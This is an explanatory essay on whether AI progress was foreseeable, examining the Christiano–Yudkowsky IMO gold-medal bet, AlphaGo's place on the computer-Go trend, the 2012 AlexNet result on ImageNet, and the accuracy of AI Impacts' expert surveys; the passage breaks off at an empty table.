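Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded one clear disagreement. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and reported Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction-market page, his estimate for gold was also below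 4% at first, but he raised it after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He reasoned that an AI might happen to get an easy set of problems in one of the four contests.

AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve "yes". Yudkowsky had been closer, although he too had thought gold unlikely. Christiano's 8% nearly matched the 8.6% that domain experts gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

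The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 16/8, or 2. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one, which gives it a probability of 67%. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. Christiano thought a smaller update would be reasonable, because he and Yudkowsky had spent at most a few hours on the question.

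The medal is even weaker evidence about trend lines. Christiano wrote in advance that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and that few people had invested in computer theorem proving, so the result would not test his claim about crowded fields. This can't be an excuse made up afterwards, because he wrote it before the result. He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

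His prediction about the hardest problem shows why it helps to fix the rules early. To avoid arguments, he defined "hardest" as problem 6, or problem 3 for certain combinations of subjects. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, though they took far longer than the contest allows. Only five contestants solved it. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under his rule the hardest problem was problem 3, which the systems failed to solve. Anyone choosing the definition afterwards could have counted the 2024 result as a success or a failure. In 2025 the hardest problem under his rule was problem 6, and the gold-level systems failed to solve it.

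Christiano and Yudkowsky also gave probabilities for a much harder mathematical task, proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In Christiano and colleagues' September 2021 discussion, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before the world economy had a sustained period of 7% annual growth. Yudkowsky guessed 40% to 65% for a machine proof before the end of the world, depending on how soon the world ended. These probabilities are close enough that either result would favour one forecaster over the other by a factor of about two at most, and Christiano said that a proof would not surprise him much.

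### What a forecaster would have to publish

If Yudkowsky's objection is right, a trend line is evidence of predictability only if someone named the series, the scale and the period used to fit the line before the outcome was known. In the example above, that means choosing one row of the table in year 4 and keeping to it. The forecaster must also give an error range and count every line they published, because publishing ten lines and later citing only the best one doesn't show that the outcome was predictable.

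Christiano's rule about crowded fields helps forecasters choose a series, but it doesn't determine the scale or the period. The 2014 Go graph had a series and a scale, but it showed past progress rather than a forecast. METR's time horizon comes closer to a line chosen in advance, because METR published the series, the scale and a doubling time in March 2025, and forecasters could check them against later models. But growth has been faster since 2024, so forecasters still had to choose between the long-run trend and the faster recent one.

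Even a line that meets all these conditions can't settle a dispute if both sides would have predicted it. Yudkowsky proposed that he and Christiano each write down where they expected AI to go over the next three years, for someone else to review afterwards. A prediction they both endorsed would earn neither of them credit if it came true.

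## Whether AlphaGo was on the trend in computer Go

Go is a good first test of these explanations because people had measured programs against human players for decades, and several had predicted when a program would beat the best humans. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in May 2017. DeepMind retired the program after the Ke Jie match, according to a short history from the University of Alberta.

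### Ranks, handicaps and ratings

Go ranks start at about 30 kyu for a beginner, count down to 1 kyu, and then rise from 1 dan to about 7 dan for the best amateurs. Professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 dan, with smaller steps. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player has on the board at the start. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots the results of programs' games against people since 1989 and counts a professional rank as a third of a stone.

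Programmers also use Elo ratings, on which a player with a 230-point lead has a 79% chance of winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, treats a 230-point lead as roughly one amateur dan on KGS, an online server where programs and people play each other.

### From slow progress to Monte Carlo tree search

A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 80 turns, which gives about 10¹²⁴ possible sequences of moves. A Go player has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives about 10³⁶⁰. No computer can search every sequence in either game, but a chess program can search a few moves deep and estimate who is ahead by counting pieces. Nobody had found a similarly simple rule for Go.

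From 1987 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered prizes to programs that could beat trainee professionals, with more than $1 million for a win without a handicap. Programs won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more, according to computer-go.info. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 collection of data on how fast programs improve, put progress in these contests at slightly less than one stone a year. The handicap fell unevenly, from 17 stones to 13 in one year and then not at all in another three. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors hardly helped, because the best programs had no good way to use them.

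That changed in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom used in his program Crazy Stone and other researchers developed at about the same time. The program plays out thousands of partly random games from the current position and counts the wins. If move A wins 73% of its games and move B wins 54%, the program prefers A and explores its continuations further. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains that the method can work without any rule for judging a position. Extra processors also help, because they can play out more games. A forecaster who fitted a trend line to the previous few years would have missed the change.

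In 2008 the program MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap. By 2011 Zen had beaten a professional with a six-stone handicap, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, and in March 2013 Crazy Stone beat a 9-dan professional with four stones. Zen's rank on the KGS Go server rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012.

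Then progress slowed. In March 2014 Crazy Stone again needed a four-stone handicap to beat a 9-dan professional, and by 2015 Zen's highest rank was only 6 dan. In *Go-bot, go*, Jonathan Schaeffer's team noted the slowdown and predicted only that programs would "eventually" match the best human players.

### How AlphaGo's networks work

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two kinds of neural network. One kind, the policy network, suggests moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, until it predicted the player's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. DeepMind then improved a copy by having it play against its own earlier versions, and this copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program.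 An earlier network had won 11% against Pachi.

A value network estimates who will win from a given position, a judgement programmers had no simple rule for. Successive positions in a game are almost identical and share one result, so a network trained on complete games memorised the results. DeepMind solved this by generating about 30 million games of self-play and training on one position from each.

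When AlphaGo has to move, it simulates many possible continuations. At each step it chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times AlphaGo has tried it. AlphaGo therefore tries moves with a high P early, but keeps returning to them only if they lead to good results. At the end of each continuation, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the finish. After the search, it plays the move it has tried most often.

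On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A larger version won all five formal games against Fan Hui but lost two of five faster, informal games to him.

### What people had predicted

Silver and colleagues write that people had thought a win over a professional was "at least a decade away". Two of the three sources they cite for this are surveys of computer games, published in 2000 and 2002, before Monte Carlo tree search existed. The third is a 2014 article in *Wired*, in which Coulom guessed that a program would win without a handicap in "maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like to make predictions.

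Others had expected it sooner. In *Re: Computers and games*, Finney (1997) reported the odds on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game. Shriver noted in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go* (2007) that Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had led the engineering of Deep Blue, was planning work that might "dethrone the best human players". In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength to the point where it would cross the best human level.

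| Year | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Players of the Foresight Exchange | 60% chance of a computer champion before 2020 |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | about ten years, so about 2017 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | about four years, so 2015 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | perhaps ten years, so about 2024 |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, a researcher on game-playing AI | five years at most, so by 2020 |

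Four of the five forecasts look good in hindsight, though Hsu was wrong about the method. He doubted that Monte Carlo techniques would play a significant role. Yamashita's forecast was the only one in the table based on an explicit trend line, and it was within a year of the match against Lee. In the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a programmer also saw no principled reason for Zen to stop improving, but gave no date.

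The same post describes an older bet. In 1997 John Tromp, an amateur player who thought Go programmers were too optimistic, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet, beating a program 4–0 at the end of 2010, but lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012, about a year after the deadline.

Newer signs also suggested that the slowdown might end. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported a neural network that used no search and beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games. The Chessprogramming wiki lists an *MIT Technology Review* article from the same month with the headline claim that neural networks "look set to thrash the best human Go players".

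Nobody had surveyed experts systematically, so these are the opinions of people whom a journalist or colleague happened to ask, or who chose to publish a view. They weren't all answering the same question, since beating one professional is much easier than beating the champion. Even after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Jonathan Schaeffer compared it to a child prodigy and expected Lee to win, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

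### How much of the lead came from hardware

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), while Crazy Stone had 32 CPUs in DeepMind's tournament between programs. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in early 2016 that comparing the two didn't separate the effect of better methods from that of a much larger budget. He pointed out that hardware alone could raise AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional level. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, whereas Grace had found that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs. Brundage still thought the result was impressive, but less sudden than it seemed.

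Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo's strength on different hardware. The last column below compares each version with Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929, counting 230 points as one dan. The comparison is approximate because AlphaGo had two seconds a move in these tests and Crazy Stone had five.

| CPUs | GPUs | AlphaGo's rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 1.1 dans |
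| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 3.5 dans |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 4.0 dans |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 4.2 dans |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 4.4 dans |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 5.0 dans |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 5.3 dans |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 5.4 dans |

Brundage was right about the range, but most of it lies among the configurations with the least hardware, where adding a second GPU gained 557 points. Going from 8 GPUs to 280, with forty times as many CPUs, gained only 278. A single machine with two GPUs would still have been three and a half dans stronger than Crazy Stone.

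Estimating how Crazy Stone would have played on more hardware gives a similar answer. Grace found that each doubling of hardware added around 100 points to earlier Go programs, and less as they got stronger. Going from 32 CPUs to 1,202 is 5.2 doublings, so Crazy Stone might have gained about 520 points at most. AlphaGo would still have led by about 690 points, or three dans.

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with some of its parts removed, which makes it possible to divide up the lead of 5.3 dans.

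| Program | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | – |
| AlphaGo on one machine, without the value network | 2,416 | 2.1 dans |
| AlphaGo on one machine, with both networks | 2,890 | 2.1 dans |
| AlphaGo on the cluster that played Fan Hui | 3,140 | 1.1 dans |

Other programmers were already working on the combination in the second row, a policy network with Monte Carlo tree search. Facebook's program Darkforest had gained two or three dans in a few months this way, and an experimental version of Zen, reportedly using neural networks, briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016. A forecaster who expected this approach to work and a rich company to run it on a cluster could have foreseen about three of the 5.3 dans. The value network supplied the other two or so, which is about two years of progress at the one dan a year that Grace had found for Zen. Adding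 the parts in a different order would change the split.

These figures leave out the hardware used for training. DeepMind trained the networks on 50 GPUs for about four weeks, or roughly four years on a single GPU, not counting the computation used to generate the self-play games. Nobody knows how much a similar amount of computation would have improved Crazy Stone. There is also no way to convert extra programmers into Elo points, so the effect of the large team is a guess.

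Brundage also wondered how much AlphaGo owed to its large collection of human games. The following year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, so the human games weren't essential.

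### The case that AlphaGo broke the trend

In January 2016 Yudkowsky described AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui as at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took it as evidence against the idea that progress always stays on a smooth curve. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Yudkowsky based his figure on the AlphaGo paper, where "at least a decade away" described what people had expected rather than a trend line.

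But extrapolating a trend can lead to the same answer. On DeepMind's scale, Fan Hui was 1,020 points, or 4.4 dans, stronger than Zen. The table shows when Zen would have caught up with him if it had kept improving from October 2015 at the same rate as in an earlier period.

| Period used | Zen's rank on KGS | Progress per year | Zen level with Fan Hui |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | 1 dan to 5 dan | 1.33 dans | early 2019 |
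| 2009–2015 | 1 dan to 6 dan | 0.83 dans | early 2021 |
| 2012–2015 | 5 dan to 6 dan | 0.33 dans | early 2029 |

AlphaGo was therefore three to thirteen years early. A forecaster who gave most weight to recent data would have used the last line, which supports Yudkowsky. Yamashita made his forecast before the slowdown, and would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated it in 2014.

Handicap games give a different result again. Computer-go.info's scale treats a 9-dan professional as an amateur 9 dan and a four-stone handicap as worth three and a half ranks. Crazy Stone's four-stone win over a 9-dan professional in March 2013 therefore put it at about 5.5 dan. Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, is at about 6.7 dan on the same scale. At one rank a year, programs should have drawn level with Fan Hui in about May 2014 and with a 9-dan professional in about September 2016. By this projection,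 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui more than a year late and Lee six months early. Starting from a similar match in March 2014 makes both projected dates a year later, so AlphaGo beat Fan Hui five months late and Lee eighteen months early.

The two measures of Fan Hui's lead over the best earlier programs differ by about three stones, and neither is reliable. DeepMind had no games between Fan Hui and Zen or Crazy Stone, so it inferred the gap from his ten games against AlphaGo and from AlphaGo's results against the other programs. The handicap line depends on a handful of games, and Zen lost its four-stone games in both 2013 and 2014. The line also places all 9-dan professionals at the same level, although Lee was one of the best players in the world.

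Older data are too inconsistent to show whether AlphaGo was on the trend. One page of computer-go.info rates the best programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu, but the site also calculates a level of about 6 kyu from games against trainee professionals that year. This five-stone difference is as large as AlphaGo's whole lead over Crazy Stone.

Later results by other programs fit the handicap line well. In July 2016 Zen beat a professional with a two-stone handicap, according to the forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*. A year later it won two even games against Chou Chun-hsun, a 9-dan professional, according to computer-go.info. The line drawn from March 2014 had implied a date of September 2017 for even games. But by then Zen's programmers could read DeepMind's paper and had support from the company Dwango, so Zen's results don't show when they would have succeeded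 without AlphaGo.

### Chess as a comparison

Forecasters had a much steadier trend to follow in chess. Grace found that the best programs on a Swedish rating list gained about 50 Elo points a year from 1985 to 2007. David Levy, a former Scottish champion who had won bets that no program would beat him, predicted 1997 as the year a program would first win a match against a reigning world champion. Deep Blue beat Kasparov that year, as Levy recalls in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*.

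AlphaGo's lead of 1,211 points over Crazy Stone would be 24 years of progress at the chess rate, but only about five years at one dan a year. Measuring the jump in points alone makes it seem far more exceptional than it was for Go.

Hardware also affected the chess record. The average program on the Swedish rating list gained 120 points in 2008, according to AI Impacts, when the list's organisers introduced faster computers and a strong new program, Rybka 3, at the same time. Part of the apparent improvement in chess software therefore came from faster computers.

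### What Go shows about the explanations

Yamashita's forecast supports the view that experts neglected a visible trend, but Coulom is a poor example of that mistake. He had worked on Crazy Stone for years, and progress really had slowed when he gave his estimate of ten years. If anything, he neglected the chance that a large company would put far more computing power and people into the problem. Game-AI researchers had discussed this about a year before the match and agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

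Match results are a misleading scale for progress in computer Go, but this explains the public's reaction better than the experts'. On DeepMind's ratings, Zen had about a 0.3% chance of beating Fan Hui in a single game, while the version of AlphaGo that played him had a 79% chance. The public saw only match results, so it missed the steps in between. Programmers also had the ratings and handicaps, yet their forecasts still differed by years.

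Judging Go's difficulty by human standards probably misled players more than programmers. The professional Michael Redmond said he often just saw the right move and couldn't explain how, which made Go seem to depend on something a machine lacked. In 2014 many players doubted that a program would ever beat the best of them, while nearly all programmers expected it to happen eventually.

The objection that people choose smooth trend lines after seeing the results is strong here. An analyst can show that AlphaGo was roughly on time or thirteen years early by choosing between ranks, ratings and handicaps and between several starting years. Yamashita published his forecast in advance, but people remember it partly because it came close, and nobody has counted the similar forecasts that failed.

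The surprise was also probably smaller than "at least a decade away" suggests. Bowling had expected superhuman play within five years, and the 1997 bettors already thought a computer would more likely than not become champion before 2020. Without a proper survey from 2014 or 2015, though, nobody can say whether Coulom's or Bowling's view was closer to the typical expert's.

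## Whether the 2012 ImageNet result was on the trend in image recognition

The 2012 ImageNet result, the best-known surprise in image recognition, came in only the third year of the ImageNet contest. Forecasters therefore had hardly any trend to follow, whereas forecasters of computer Go had decades of games to study.

### The contest and its winners

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students built. From 2010 to 2017, an annual contest used part of it. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and the programs then labelled new images.

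Each test image had one official label, even if it showed several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, with nothing in the image to indicate which one was the official label. The organisers therefore let programs give five answers for each image and counted an image as wrong only if none of the five matched the label. A program's top-5 error is the share of images it got wrong under this rule.

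The table combines results from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the contest slides *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winning method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | hand-designed features | 25.8% |
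| 2012 | deep neural network (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | deep neural network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | deep neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | deep neural network | 3.57% |
| 2016 | deep neural network | 3.0% |
| 2017 | deep neural network | 2.25% |

People often compare these results with a human error rate of about 5%, which comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. The first annotator practised on 500 images and then got 5.1% of 1,500 test images wrong, spending about a minute on each. The second practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 wrong. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category. At least one of the two was right on 97.6% of the 204 images that both labelled.

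The first annotator's error rate of 5.1% was measured on 1,500 images, which gives a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way. Microsoft announced in 2015 that its system had passed human performance with an error rate of 4.94%, but that difference is well within the margin. The system that won that year's contest, with an error rate of 3.57%, was more clearly better than the first annotator. However, many of the human mistakes came from confusing dog breeds and other similar animals, which few people have learned to tell apart.

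### How AlexNet worked

The winners of 2010 and 2011 used features that researchers had designed by hand, and most of the expertise went into deciding what to measure. Their programs measured local patterns such as edges in many small patches of each image, combined its measurements into a long list of numbers, and trained a fairly simple classifier on these lists.

AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered, learned from the images what to measure. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect the same pattern anywhere in it. During training, many of the 96 filters in the first layer came to respond to edges or patches of colour. Four more convolutional layers combined these responses into more complex patterns, and three final layers turned the patterns into a probability for each category.

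Yann LeCun had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits about twenty years before AlexNet. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, AlexNet differed little from those networks except in size. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters.

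Graphics processors made it practical to train a network this large. Krizhevsky's team used two of them for five to six days, making about 90 passes through the training images. Ordinary processors would have been hundreds of times slower, so the same training would have taken more than a year. The team also had to keep such a large network from memorising its examples, so they trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the images and switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each step, a technique called dropout.

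*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017 reprint) reports an error of 18.2% for a single network and 16.4% for an average of five. Using a second processor, which allowed a larger network, reduced the error by 1.2 points. The runner-up's error was 26.2%, so even a single network beat it by eight points, and most of the lead came from training a large network on many images.

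### What specialists expected

In a prologue to the reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most vision researchers thought a system had to be carefully designed by hand, and that a leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks. The contest entries fit this account. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one entered in 2012. By 2014, nearly every entry was a deep network.

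Li was surprised too, though she had been watching the scores. Understanding AI quotes her memoir, in which she calls the gains of the first two years incremental and says she had begun to wonder whether ImageNet had failed. She thought of neural networks as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". When Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012, LeCun reportedly stood up and called it a turning point in the history of computer vision.

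These accounts are mostly recollections, and several come from people who have a reason to exaggerate how much others doubted them. But hindsight bias tends to make people remember past events as less surprising than they were, so memories of astonishment deserve some weight. Few forecasts were recorded in advance, and neither Krizhevsky's team nor Understanding AI cites a numerical forecast of the winning error rate in 2012.

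The closest forecast was for CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images in ten categories. In April 2011 Andrej Karpathy, who later worked on the ImageNet paper with Russakovsky, labelled 400 of the images by hand and got about 94% right. The best program got about 80%. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), he predicted that programs would find it hard to beat 80% and that the limit was perhaps 85–90%, because there were too few training images to cover the variety in the test images. By 2015 programs had reached 95%, and he added a note saying his prediction was "way off".

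Karpathy (2012) also published a gloomy blog post, *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, in the same month as the Florence workshop. It discussed a photograph of President Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighed himself. To get the joke, a computer would have to understand mirrors, weight, embarrassment and what each person could see. Karpathy doubted that more data and a clever learning algorithm would be enough. AlexNet's score didn't prove him wrong, because understanding a whole scene is far harder than naming an object. But the post is evidence that a well-informed researcher had little faith in the general approach of learning from more data.

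### The same results on three scales

On a plot of the error itself, AlexNet's 2012 result looks like a break in the trend. The error falls by 2.4 points in 2011 and by 9.4 points in 2012. No later drop is larger than 5.0 points, and the line flattens as it approaches zero.

AlexNet's 2012 result looks ordinary on a logarithmic axis. The winning error rate fell by 9% in 2011 and 36% in 2012, then by 29%, 43%, 47%, 16% and 25% over the next five years, so AlexNet's improvement is only the third largest. It also ranks third on a log-odds scale. The odds of a correct answer grew by a factor of 1.13 in 2011 and 1.77 in 2012, but by 1.85 in 2014 and 1.94 in 2015. On both scales, 2011 is the unusual year because there was so little progress.

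A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all eight errors has the error falling by 33% a year, and the fit is very good (R² = 0.98). The line gives an error of 15.1% for 2012, so AlexNet was slightly behind the trend. Nobody could have used this line to forecast AlexNet's result, because six of the eight points are AlexNet and the deep networks that followed it.

### AI Impacts' case study

A fairer test uses only the results available before the 2012 contest. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* ran this test as part of the group's search for discontinuities. With only two earlier years of data, the shape of the curve was "entirely ambiguous", so AI Impacts measured AlexNet's jump on three scales. The table adds a fourth scale, log-odds, calculated the same way, and the forecast each scale would have given.

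| Quantity that keeps changing at its 2010–2011 rate | Forecast error for 2012 | Size of AlexNet's jump |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 23.4% | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error | 23.6% | 4 years |
| Log-odds of a correct answer | 23.5% | 4 years |
| 1 / error | 23.8% | 6 years |

The forecasts are almost identical, and all are about seven points too high. A better scale would not have helped a forecaster in 2011, although it makes the whole series look much smoother now.

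AI Impacts correctly concluded that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years on any of its scales, but this is weaker evidence for smooth progress than it sounds. On the linear scale, the error rate had been falling by 2.4 percentage points a year, so even a program that labelled every image correctly would have been only 9.75 years ahead of the trend, short of the ten-year threshold. On the logarithmic scale, an error rate of 9.7% would have been enough, but no winner achieved that until 2014.

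The rate of progress before 2012 is also uncertain, because the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, so the winners were not tackling quite the same task. These changes can't explain the jump in 2012, though, because Krizhevsky's team also tested their network on the 2010 images. Its error rate was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best previously published result.

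A forecast for 2012 also depended on whether the forecaster extended the winners' record or a single team's. The Xerox team's error fell by 7.8 points, from 33.6% in 2010, when it came second, to 25.8% in 2011, when it won. Another drop of that size would have
 brought its error to 18.0% in 2012, close to AlexNet's score. Expecting one would have been poor reasoning, because much of the team's gain came from catching up with the previous winner. The Xerox team's error in 2012 was 27.1%.

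### Neural networks on smaller images

Some specialists could look back on a longer record of neural network results. By the mid-1990s, LeCun's networks read handwriting well enough for banks to use them to process cheques. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite 2011 and 2012 papers by Dan Cireşan's group on deep networks for classifying images, and report that the best error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, was below 0.3%, close to human performance. On CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky's group had an error of 11% with a four-layer network, against about 20% for the best program Karpathy knew of in April 2011, but they published the 11% figure together with the ImageNet result.

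Interest in deep learning was also growing. IPAM's *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012) mentions a summer school on the subject that LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng organised at the mathematics institute that year. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a network on graphics processors to recognise speech, and by his account he told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy the same hardware.

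Someone who followed this work had good reason to expect a strong neural network on ImageNet before long, but sceptics also had reason for doubt. LeCun and others had tried to move from digits to larger and more complex images, with poor results, and neural networks had gone out of fashion partly because of this. ImageNet also had a hundred times as many categories as CIFAR-10. Most researchers thought the earlier failures were the fault of the method itself, while Hinton, in a lecture titled *The ups and downs of back propagation*, blamed slow computers and small datasets. A forecaster who accepted Hinton's explanation in 2010 could have predicted that the method would work once both problems were solved, and ImageNet and programmable graphics processors had largely solved them.

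### Forecasting a score and forecasting a method

In late 2011 a forecaster could have tried to predict either the winning score in 2012 or the kind of program that would achieve it. Experts tend to predict the score by asking how much further the methods they know can go.

Programs that used hand-designed features stopped improving in 2012. The best of them had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. An expert who expected these methods to stall would have forecast their results accurately but missed the winning score by almost ten points, because a different method won. Someone who ignored the methods and extended the trend in winning scores would have missed by seven points, which is a little better but still a surprise.

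The advantage is much larger in the following years. A forecaster could have assumed that the error rate would keep falling by 36% a year, as it had with AlexNet, without asking which networks would achieve it.

| Year | Forecast error | Winning error |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 4.2% | 3.57% |
| 2016 | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 1.7% | 2.25% |

An expert would have needed to foresee several new network designs to get as close. Krizhevsky's team made a rougher forecast of the same kind, writing that faster processors and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. Designers didn't rely on those alone, but training compute grew quickly after 2012 and errors kept falling. The table still benefits from hindsight, since a cautious forecaster might have averaged the 2011 and 2012 rates of improvement and expected an error of about 10% in 2014.

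Steady progress also depends on someone entering the new method in time. If Krizhevsky's team had not entered, the winning error rate in 2012 would have been 26.2%, and the forecast of about 23.5% would have been too optimistic. Other groups were working on similar networks, so a deep network would probably have won within a few years. The long-run trend might have been much the same, with the jump in a different year.

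## How accurate surveys of AI researchers have been

Perhaps AI progress hasn't surprised experts as often as people think. Researchers' misjudgments about Go or image recognition make good stories, so people remember them longer than correct forecasts. In 2016, for example, AI researchers gave even odds that a program would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2019, and a program reached that level in 2019.

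Testing this view requires asking many researchers about many milestones and later scoring every answer, including the unremarkable ones. The best attempt so far is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The poker forecast comes from this survey.

### How the survey works

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences about when AI will be able to do tasks ranging from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories would need less than a year to get AI to do it. The survey has kept the same 32 tasks since 2016, with minor edits, and had added seven more by 2023. In 2023 each person answered questions about only four tasks, so each task got about 250 answers.

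Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half name the years by which they would put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance for set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combines the answers by fitting a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaging the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

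The most quoted date is for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar question covers every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

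The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at two conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded this to six conferences and journals. The fourth survey, in December 2024, had over 1,000 respondents, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026.

### Levermore's scoring of the 2016 forecasts

The strongest evidence that people have exaggerated the surprise comes from Levermore (2023). In February 2023, six and a half years after the 2016 survey, Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored its forecasts for all 32 tasks. A feasible task could still take a laboratory up to a year to achieve, so he compared what AI had publicly achieved by that date with the chances the median expert gave for the first five and a half years. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15. He estimated that the experts had expected about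 nine.

The experts gave chances for only three dates, so Levermore usually rounded down. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted it as 10%. The following table groups his verdicts by these rounded chances.

| Rounded chance | Milestones | Reached | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

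The Brier score over all 32 forecasts is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Each of the six milestones that AI reached despite a 10% forecast adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the sum of squared errors, and together they account for about 70% of it. The six were transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering two kinds of open question, explaining moves in a computer game, and generating a video of a scene from a new angle. All but the last involve language or code. The four milestones that AI missed despite a 50% forecast were winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry.

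Levermore also calculated how the experts would have scored with different dates.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
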